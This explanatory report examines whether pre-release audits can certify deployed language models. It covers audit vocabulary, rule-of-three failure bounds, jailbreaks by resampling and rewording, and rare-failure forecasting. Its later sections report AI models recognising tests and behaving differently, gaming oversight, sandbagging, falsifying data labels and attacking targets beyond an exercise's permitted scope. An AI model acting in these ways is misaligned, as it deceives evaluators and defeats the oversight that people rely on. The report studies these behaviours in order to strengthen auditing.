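# Whether a safety audit before release can certify a deployed language model, and who should run it

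## What is a safety audit, and what would it certify?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text and code and, increasingly, operates other software. It does this using billions of numerical settings called weights, which its developer sets by training the program on very large amounts of text. Millions of people use the leading models, in chat products or inside other companies' software, but hardly any of them can check how safe a model is. They rely on what the developer tells them, and sometimes on what an outside body reports after testing the model.

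A safety audit is a structured examination of a language model, or of the product around it, against criteria fixed in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, such as in cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as giving false medical information; theft of or tampering with models and user data; and social effects, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The paper also observes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

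In this report, "model" means the trained network alone, and "system" means the model plus the instructions, filters, tools and monitoring that surround it in use.

### One model, from training to its first quarterly review

A hypothetical developer starts training a model in January. The model's weights begin as roughly random numbers, and for some months the developer's computers adjust them so that the model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. Engineers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. In spring they train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

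By June the developer has a checkpoint it wants to sell. Engineers add written instructions that the model receives before every conversation, filters that block some questions and answers, tools such as web search, and monitoring for abuse. The developer then tests the model. Most leading developers follow a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and how they will respond to each level of danger. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include such developers, staff usually measure whether the model can do certain dangerous things, such as substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If it can, they add safeguards, test those, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

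A pre-release audit takes place when the model is nearly finished but not yet launched. The developer may give the auditor a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. At launch in July, the developer publishes a system card, which describes the system's properties and risks.

The developer keeps changing the product after July. In August it lets the system run code, in September it loosens a filter because customers complain about refusals, and in October it puts a newer checkpoint behind the same product name. A production review at the end of September would go through three months of records of what people used the system for, what went wrong, which settings changed and who approved the changes. Its findings might go into a risk report, a developer's periodic account of the dangers its systems pose and how well its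 safeguards contain them.

The September reviewers would examine a system that runs code and has a looser filter, neither of which the June auditors saw. The October checkpoint would not get its first review until the end of December, unless swapping it in triggered a new audit.

### Evaluation, verification, assessment, audit

Brundage and colleagues give separate meanings to "evaluation", "verification" and "assessment", which people in the field use loosely. An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, such as giving the June checkpoint 200 hacking exercises and counting how many it solves. Verification means confirming a particular claim, for instance that the developer ran those exercises on the checkpoint it later released. Assessment can mean either or both.

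An audit is a more structured kind of assessment, in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure other people that the claims are accurate, that the organisation meets the relevant standards, or both. So a researcher who posts a model's score on the hacking exercises has evaluated the model but not audited it.

Checking a company's claims is of little use if the claims are weak. In an example from the same proposal, a company claims only that it thought about safety before deploying its system, and an auditor could fully confirm that claim. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to hold companies to outside standards as well as to their own statements.

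Certification is a further step. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines it as attestation by a third party, where attestation means issuing a statement that an object has been shown to meet specified requirements. The definition does not mention safety, so a certificate's value depends on the requirements chosen. The vocabulary also notes that the statement does not by itself carry any legal guarantee.

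The same vocabulary distinguishes verification from validation, and the distinction matters a lot for language models. Verification confirms that a claim about something that has already happened is true, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An auditor can verify that the model refused 99 of 100 dangerous requests in June. Under these definitions, though, an auditor can at most find it plausible that the system will be safe for the public to use this autumn, which is presumably what users care about more.

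### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classify checks by the checker's relationship to what is being checked. A first-party check is done by the organisation that provides it. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a buyer. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in it.

A consultant who acts for the developer and under its control is still doing a first-party check, even if the report carries another firm's name. Regulators who protect consumers appear among the examples of second parties, since they represent the users' interest. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, list government bodies among possible third-party auditors. The label itself matters little, but a reader who sees "independent third party" on a report should ask which sense its writer meant.

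ISO/IEC also distinguish independence (freedom from another organisation's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). An outside firm can be independent without being impartial if it hopes to be hired again next year.

Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, say that a first-party statement, meaning the supplier's own declaration, is generally suitable where the consequences of failure are low, where there are suitable penalties for selling a bad product, or where the product can be taken off the market. A leading language model's failures could have serious consequences, but while the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can switch it off in an afternoon. Once the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, it can no longer withdraw the model this way.

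European product law combines self-declaration with outside review. Under the CE mark, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, manufacturers of most goods declare conformity themselves, based on tests and documents for which they are legally liable, while an accredited outside body reviews high-risk goods.

### What the mark on a coffee maker rests on

Carnahan and Phelps describe certification as a series of steps. Someone examines an object, gathers evidence on whether it meets stated requirements, decides, and issues a statement. Later checks keep the statement valid, and another body vouches for the certifier's competence. For this question, certification has four requirements: an object that doesn't change, a standard, evidence, and a body that is accountable for the statement. Certifying an electric coffee maker, for example, can meet all four.

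A certifier tests only a few machines, so its certificate is meaningful only if the machines the factory makes afterwards match them. UL Solutions, the American company whose mark appears on about 22 billion products a year, handles this with a written description of each product. According to UL Solutions' *Follow Up Services*, the manufacturer must be able to show that what it makes fits that description, including the materials and components, and it can take a request for a construction change to the company's field engineer. Engineers also visit the factories, normally without warning (UL Solutions 2023). Another procedure covers equipment that someone alters after certification. For electrical switchboards, IAEI Magazine's *UL Question Corner* describes a separate label for the modification, placed next to the original mark, with a serial number that leads to a report on what the engineer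 examined and what limits apply.

**The standard** has to cover whatever could hurt someone. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, for which an electrical safety standard would be inadequate if it covered the cord but not the heating element.

The evidence is a laboratory's report on a fixed set of tests run on sample machines. Testing a sample is enough because machines from one production line are nearly alike and a heating element behaves in much the same way no matter who switches it on.

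The federal safety agency OSHA decides which laboratories can certify equipment for American workplaces. Its rule requires a laboratory to be independent, inspect production at the factory, and check in the field that nobody misuses its mark. OSHA continues to audit laboratories after recognising them. If a certified product, such as a coffee maker, later fails to meet the standard, the body that issued the certificate can suspend or withdraw it.

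### The same requirements for a language model

A model is better suited to certification than a coffee maker in one respect, because a developer can store a checkpoint and copy it perfectly, while no factory can make perfect copies of its products. But nobody uses a checkpoint on its own. Brundage and colleagues list other things that shape a deployed system's behaviour, including its standing instructions, filters, tools, search sources, memory of earlier conversations, usage limits and alarm thresholds. A developer may also send some users' requests to a different model, or change the routing rules by time of day. A change to any of these after an audit is called configuration drift, and it can happen while the weights stay the same.

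An audit also applies only to the systems the auditors saw. A developer typically runs many at once, including previews for partners, versions tuned for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product has. An auditor can be right about the flagship and miss a riskier system run by the same developer.

A certificate could still include a written description like UL's, naming the checkpoint, the filter settings and the permitted tools, and it could lapse when the developer changed any of them. But there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new audit. Most people would agree that a system needs one if it gains the ability to move money and doesn't need one if the developer corrects a typo in its instructions, but most real changes lie somewhere in between.

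Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria existed for the most advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum likewise concedes that, without technical standards, outside assessors design their studies differently and produce results that are hard to compare. In the meantime, an auditor can check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. This holds the company to its word, but it also lets the company decide whether the audit covers the main hazards.

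Language models are also harder to test than coffee makers, which get only one kind of input. People can type anything into a language model, so a good answer to one question is weak evidence about how it will answer the next. The model can even answer the same question differently on different tries. A test may also measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biology quiz that measures general knowledge of microbes rather than the ability to make a weapon.

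A certificate needs a body that answers for what it states. People already audit models, but mostly under privately negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating a scheme to accredit auditors and an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke the accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

Some of the four gaps are easier to close than others. Committees can write standards, and governments or industries can set up accrediting bodies, as other industries have done, though this takes years and much argument. It is harder to get evidence that covers an open-ended range of uses for a model that its owner keeps changing, and money and goodwill alone will probably not solve that problem.

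An auditor could instead certify the developer's procedures for testing, approving changes and handling incidents, which change more slowly than its product. Carnahan and Phelps describe certificates for management systems, meaning the way an organisation runs some part of its work, such as information security or food safety. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues want audits of the whole company. But a management system certificate doesn't cover the product itself, so a well-run company can hold one and still release a model with a fault that nobody found.

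### How sure, and for how long

Auditors in older fields state how much confidence they offer, mostly using two grades. For limited assurance, the auditor asks questions, reads documents, looks for anything odd, and reports that nothing turned up to suggest that the statement being audited is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers and tests much more evidence and gives an opinion that the statement is right in all important respects. Reasonable assurance is high but never complete, because auditors work from samples and can miss a determined fraud.

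Most people do not read the terms of an audit, and accountants speak of an expectations gap between what people think an audit guarantees and what the auditor undertook to do. This gap seems likely to be wide for AI. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. In their sample conclusion for the lowest level, auditors who tested a system from outside for three weeks found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A company could call that system "independently audited" without lying, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count so short an exercise as an audit.

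Audit reports also differ in the period they cover. SOC 2 reports, which are well established among software companies, come in two types. In both, an outside accounting firm follows rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants to examine the controls a service company uses to protect its customers' data. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

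Suppose the imaginary developer has a rule that two engineers must approve every change to its filters. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the auditor would read the rule and confirm that the approval software enforces it. For a Type 2 report covering July to December, the auditor would also sample, say, forty filter changes, check each for two approvals, and list any that lacked them.

A pre-release audit has the same limits as Type 1. It covers a single date, and before launch there is no record of public use. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that in outside reviews of safety cases, the documents show how the developer meant the safeguards to work, but the reviewer sees little of how they hold up in operation.

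A quarterly production review is closer to Type 2, but covers a shorter period. It could establish that the filters ran every day from July to September and that all forty changes had their two signatures. To find out whether one of those changes made the system dangerous, someone would still have to test the system as it stood after the change.

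## How much does a clean test result prove?

Suppose the auditors of the hypothetical June system send it 10,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. The developer could truthfully report a failure rate of 0.0% in testing. But a system that gives a harmful answer to one request in 50,000 would pass the same test about four times out of five. The auditors can calculate a limit that the system's failure rate is probably below, but they can't conclude that it never fails.

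### The rule of three

Let p be the true failure rate, meaning the share of requests that get a harmful answer. The chance that the system passes one randomly chosen test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3, and

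p ≈ 3/n

When an audit runs n tests and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than this, the auditors would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. The bound isn't an estimate of the failure rate, which may be much lower or even zero.

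Drug companies have the same problem with side effects that never appear in a trial. Regulators require the rule of three in such cases, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods.

For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each of them sent one request a week, a 0.03% failure rate would mean 360,000 failures a week. One request each is a low guess, since people send language models billions of queries a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026).

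| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week this allows, at 1.2 billion requests | The same, if the grader catches only 80% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,600,000 | 4,500,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 360,000 | 450,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,600 | 4,500 |
| 300,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 12 | 15 |

Whether a bound is good enough depends on the harm. A company could probably tolerate 3,600 rude answers a week, but 12 usable sets of instructions for a biological weapon would be far too many. Auditors would need about 300 million clean tests to lower the bound to one in 100 million, and a person or a program would have to grade all of them.

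The bound can also be too loose to show whether a safety measure works. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small open model to write safer code for comparing two secret tokens. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the test's running time can leak information about the secret. The original and the retrained model each typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs. By the rule of three, either could still have been failing up to 0.15% of the time, so these runs could not show whether the training had helped. A few hundred thousand runs were needed to show that it had.

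Reichherzer and colleagues write that "zero is not a rate". In their example, OpenAI's system card for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model tried to get around a check called auto-review in 0.0% of samples. A reader needs the number of samples to calculate an upper bound on the true rate.

The derivation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditors wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 100 times, they may have learned much less than they would have from 10,000 separate questions. The rule of three also no longer applies if the first run finds six failures, the developer fixes them, and the auditors repeat the same 10,000 questions with a clean result. The developer has by then adjusted the system to pass those questions, so the auditors need new ones.

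### When the grader misses failures

When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thorough their detection methods were. For language models, the detection method is usually a second model, called a grader or judge, that reads each answer and labels it harmful or harmless.

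Suppose the grader catches 80% of harmful answers. If the true failure rate is p, the grader reports failures at a rate of 0.8p, and a clean run of n tests limits only that reported rate. So 0.8p is at most about 3/n, and p is at most about 3.75/n. For 10,000 tests, the bound on p rises from 0.03% to 0.0375%.

That is a modest correction, but it assumes that the auditors know the 80% figure and that the misses are spread evenly across types of failure. Auditors can measure a grader's catch rate only on failures they already know about. A grader that catches every insult but no faulty medical advice could still score 80% on a mixed set of examples, and the auditors would have no upper bound on how often the model gives faulty medical advice. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that model judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm in ways a judge doesn't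 detect.

Graders also wrongly flag harmless answers. A grader that does this once in 20,000 answers adds 5 false failures per 100,000, which may outnumber the true ones when real failures are very rare. Auditors can correct these errors by reading the few flagged answers, but they can't read the hundreds of thousands of answers that the grader passed to find the failures it missed.

### Test questions and real questions

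The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate for requests like those in the test. If real users send different requests, the bound may be too high or too low.

In a 2026 OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues directly compared the company's standard safety tests with how its models behaved in ChatGPT after release. The standard tests use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, so they should be harder than ordinary use. For extremist content, the test measured a 0.0% rate of unsafe answers for GPT-5.4 and for each of the three models before it. After release, graders flagged 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers, almost six times the rate for the previous model.

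These results are consistent with each other. The company would have needed about 65,000 clean tests, drawn at random from real use, to rule out a rate of 4.6 per 100,000. But someone who read only the test results would have thought nothing had changed.

Williams and colleagues propose testing the new model on real conversations. They take recent chats with the old model, remove identifying details and have the new model replace the old model's last reply. Graders then count the bad replies, and their share is used to forecast how often the new model will fail after release. The company can later check this forecast against real traffic. Using real conversations also makes the model less likely to detect the test and behave differently.

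When the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between models, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the standard tests. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. However, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each failure would stay as common as in the previous model. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can probably reduce.

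Sample size still limits the method. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a separate check for new kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, the researchers sampled about 700,000 items from real traffic and found none. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.0004%, but theirs was 0.00286%, nearly seven times higher, because they assumed that reviewers would notice a new kind of failure only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds at once. Even this bound holds only if reviewers never miss a kind that appears ten times. At 1.2 billion requests a week, the bound would allow about 34,000 weekly failures of a kind nobody had identified.

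Outside auditors also face the problem that real conversations are private and, as OpenAI concedes, developers usually cannot share them. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still much more useful than no estimate, at least for ordinary chat. They did not test whether public data would work as well for systems that run code or use other tools.

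### People who look for failures

Ordinary users find failures by chance, but somebody who wants bomb-making instructions will try one wording after another until something works, and may then post that prompt online. A failure that affects one random request in 100 million could then happen thousands of times in a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also says that jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, can make very rare failures much more common.

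An attacker can often get a harmful reply without a clever prompt, by asking the same question many times. Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly harmful questions to five small open models, with no tricks. When they took only each model's single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the questions. When they asked each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. The most resistant of the five, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. A model picks its words partly at random, so an attacker who automates the asking can still get a harmful reply to a question the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000. With 10,000 attempts at those odds, the attacker has a 63% chance of success.

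Rewording a question can also change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. The same researchers had another model rephrase 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. One question about spreading xenophobia had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but the worst of its 25 rewordings had about a one-in-five chance. An auditor who tested only the original wording, even a million times, would have badly underestimated the risk.

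These models were small and lacked the filters and account bans of a commercial product, so the figures don't carry over directly to ChatGPT. A developer that blocks users after a few suspicious requests makes 10,000 attempts much harder. But the results do mean that an audit needs both a failure rate for ordinary use, which random sampling can provide, and a separate account of how much effort it takes to break the system on purpose.

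For the second of these, auditors use red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately search for failures. This is a much better way to find rare failures than random sampling, but a clean result is harder to interpret. If ten skilled people attack a system for two weeks and find no failures, the auditors can't calculate a failure rate by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. They know only that those people, using those methods, didn't succeed in that time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that automated searches may find a failure so contrived that no user would ever meet it, or miss a real one because they cover the wrong kinds of prompt.

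### Failing to find a capability

Auditors test what a model can do, as well as whether it gives harmful answers. A clean result on an ability test may only mean that the testers didn't get the model to show its full ability. Testers call this work elicitation, and they do it through better instructions, better tools, more attempts or extra training.

Suppose the auditors give the June checkpoint 200 hacking exercises and it solves none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on its success rate at similar exercises with the same instructions, tools and time. That bound does not apply if a user gives the model a debugger, lets it keep notes, writes instructions based on years of experience, and runs each exercise fifty times. Repeating the auditors' test any number of times would not help, because every run would still use their setup and not the user's better one.

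The number of attempts a tester allows can greatly affect the result. Angell and colleagues tested 10,000 times to measure whether models would answer, rather than whether they could, but the same arithmetic applies to a hard exercise that a model solves once in 1,000 tries. A tester who allows one attempt will almost certainly record a failure, while an attacker who can automatically check whether a break-in worked may be willing to pay for 1,000 attempts.

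It is easier to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it isn't. A tester needs one successful run to show that a model can break into a certain type of server, and others can inspect and repeat that run. The tester should also check that the model hadn't simply memorised the answer from its training data, but this is manageable. To show that the model can't break in, the tester would have to rule out every prompt, tool and number of attempts that anybody might use, including tools that don't exist yet.

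Testers can still make a negative result more informative. They can train a copy of the model to attempt the task, try several sets of tools, and report how the score changed as they put in more effort. If the score stopped rising well before they ran out of money, it is probably close to the model's real ability. If the score was still rising when testing ended, readers should treat it as a minimum.

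### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Random sampling would need hundreds of millions of tests to put an upper limit on how often the rarest failures occur, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, proposed the best-known method.

Every question has some probability of producing a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability, and a single refusal doesn't show how high it is. The tester can estimate this probability by asking the question many times. For a particular harmful sentence, the tester can also calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word. A set of 1,000 questions with no failures then yields 1,000 probabilities, some much higher than others.

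The method uses only the ten highest probabilities. It converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plots the scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score higher. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that the top scores will often lie close to a straight line. The forecaster fits this line and extends it to estimate how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set.

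Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. With ten times as many questions, the exponent shrank by a third. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 questions would have a chance of about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 a chance of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or one in 60. A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would most likely have seen no harmful answers.

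Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's own Claude models, using machine-written requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

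A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, although it's far better than knowing only that no failures occurred. The other limits are more serious. In the experiments, the larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller one, while going from 1,000 test questions to 1.2 billion weekly requests is more than a millionfold increase. The researchers drew both sets from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when users change what they ask or when attackers learn from their failures. In most of the work, they measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which leaves out all the other ways to give the same instructions.

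Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on more varied material, using real WildChat prompts labelled "toxic". They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. Their explanation is that a small sample can miss a whole category of input. In one constructed example, every prompt tries to get a secret password out of the model, but only 0.32% end in text that a computer search has optimised to break the model. A sample of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a set of 891 usually contains at least one. The line fitted to those 44 prompts describes only the cruder attempts, so the forecast can be far too low once an optimised one appears.

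The original accuracy figures don't seem reassuring enough to offset this result. Jones and colleagues generated all their requests for a given substance from one instruction, so those requests were probably much more alike than requests from the public. However, an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, and nobody has published a comparable check on a leading commercial system using its real traffic.

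Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures lie on the line, instead of changing the forecast. In the password example, this cut the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. They had to add a safeguard to the training, because without it the forecast improved partly by making the model worse, and the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They tried the method only on models much smaller than the leading ones.

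Two other methods make failures common enough to count, then adjust for the increase to estimate the normal rate. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then weight each harmful answer down by how much likelier the change made it. If 50 out of 500 answers are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely as it would be from the normal model, the normal rate is 50/500 divided by 1,000, or one in 10,000. Measuring that rate directly would take many thousands of answers. Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training, push it back toward its earlier state until failures are frequent, and estimate the normal rate from those results. With about 1,000 graded answers, they could estimate rates down to roughly one in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

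An auditor who can only send questions and read answers can't use either method. The first requires the model's weights, and the second requires two checkpoints and the full list of probabilities for every next word. Both also start from a failure that somebody has already defined, such as an unsafe way of comparing passwords, so they can't give a rate for failures nobody has thought to look for.

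## Does a model behave the same when it is being tested?

An upper bound calculated from clean test runs is valid only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that all forms of evaluation depend on this assumption, and that it may fail for advanced systems, which could adapt to the test. In an early example the paper includes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 correctly recognised that it was being tested and decided against misbehaving. A model's ability to tell that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

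### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test. In the laboratory, a car on rollers follows a set pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. The software used signals like these to switch the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate but were a very poor guide to pollution on the road. Researchers noticed the difference when they drove cars fitted with measuring equipment.

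A language model could mislead its testers in a similar way, but the two cases differ in two respects. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training includes a great deal of text about AI and, later, many graded exercises. Investigators could also find and read the rule in Volkswagen's code, but a model's weights contain no readable rule of that kind.

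Volkswagen's software always made the car cleaner during a test, but a model that recognises a test may behave as it otherwise would, or may behave worse because its actions there have no real consequences. A regulator can also test a car on a public road, whereas an auditor can't give a model a real chance to sabotage a power station.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

In their work on replaying old conversations, Williams and colleagues measured the evaluation awareness of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they showed a fresh copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from real use or a test. Second, they had a monitor (another model) search GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was being evaluated. Third, a separate monitor looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee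 the answer.

The table compares real conversations with replayed ones and with two kinds of standard test: a set of tests for scheming and SWE-Bench, a public coding test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned with the developers' aims while secretly pursuing something else.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests | SWE-Bench |
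|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels the transcript a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Model writes that it is under evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 0% |
| Model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 29.06% |

The model mostly recognised tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It also mistook about one real conversation in twenty for a test, largely because some users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

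The SWE-Bench column shows that GPT-5.2 could identify every transcript as a test when asked, but that the first monitor never detected it writing this while it worked. An auditor who reads only the model's reasoning could therefore miss most of its ability to recognise tests.

Models seem to be writing more often that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported a rate of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Some models searched for files with names like grader.py or reasoned about what the grader would reward. Since the two figures come from different models, they don't show how much the training contributed.

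OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra showed written awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the same high setting. Anthropic's measurements are less consistent. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, reports that the model expressed more awareness than two other recent Anthropic models, but that data from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic apparently believes the Petri result is wrong.

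### What Apollo declined to conclude

Apollo tested a nearly final version of Astra for three days. It judged that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment or misalignment, because the model showed so much evaluation awareness and the testing time was so short. In one simulated research task, for example, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher.

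The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had the opposite problem, because Astra behaved badly in its tests. The institute gave the model hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500.

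Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, the results are much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. But this is not very comforting because, according to the institute, models from other companies had wrongly stated in earlier incidents that parts of a real environment were simulated, and had then gone outside their permitted scope.

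### Recognising a test and changing behaviour

Suppose auditors run 1,000 tests. In 500, the model writes that it is probably being tested, and it never misbehaves. In the other 500, it misbehaves five times. The overall rate is 0.5%, but the rate when the model doesn't mention a test is 1%, which is probably a better forecast for ordinary use. Now suppose the model also recognised 400 of the second 500 tests without saying so, and behaved well in all of them. All five failures then came from the 100 tests it didn't recognise, a rate of 5%.

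This calculation assumes that the model behaved well because it recognised the test, but it may have had other reasons. The tests that are easiest to recognise could also be the ones where the right action is most obvious, or the model might refuse to steal a password whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

OpenAI uses the term oversight gaming for when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, then acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful. A monitor identifies these cases from the chain of thought, but OpenAI concedes that the monitor's judgement can't establish cause. Still, a model's awareness of being tested almost certainly affects results sometimes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced alignment tests on current models.

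A rough check is to leave out the cases in which a model mentions a test. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees and had Astra and Sol each redo the final turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a 53% reduction. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model wrote that it might be in a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Written awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but Astra could still have behaved better because it recognised tests without writing so.

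### Deliberate underperformance

A model may score low on a test of a dangerous skill because the testers failed to elicit the skill, or because it underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. An auditor who missed sandbagging might approve a dangerous system with weaker safeguards than it needs.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a contest at the UK AI Security Institute to find out whether auditors would notice sandbagging. One team of three or four people prepared five models. Some were sandbaggers, trained to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, a sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, to prove that it still had the ability. The other models were harmless decoys that had kept their abilities, but the team could give them odd habits, such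 as switching languages, to confuse the auditors.

A second team, acting as auditors, had to work out which models were sandbagging without knowing how any of them had been trained. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three decoys. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could also train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still got three of the five wrong, which is slightly worse than the average result of tossing a coin for each model.

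The auditors did better in an easier practice round, where reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly worked, though they still missed one sandbagger. In the main contest, measurements of internal activity correctly flagged one sandbagger but also produced false alarms, and the auditors struggled to tell which signals to trust.

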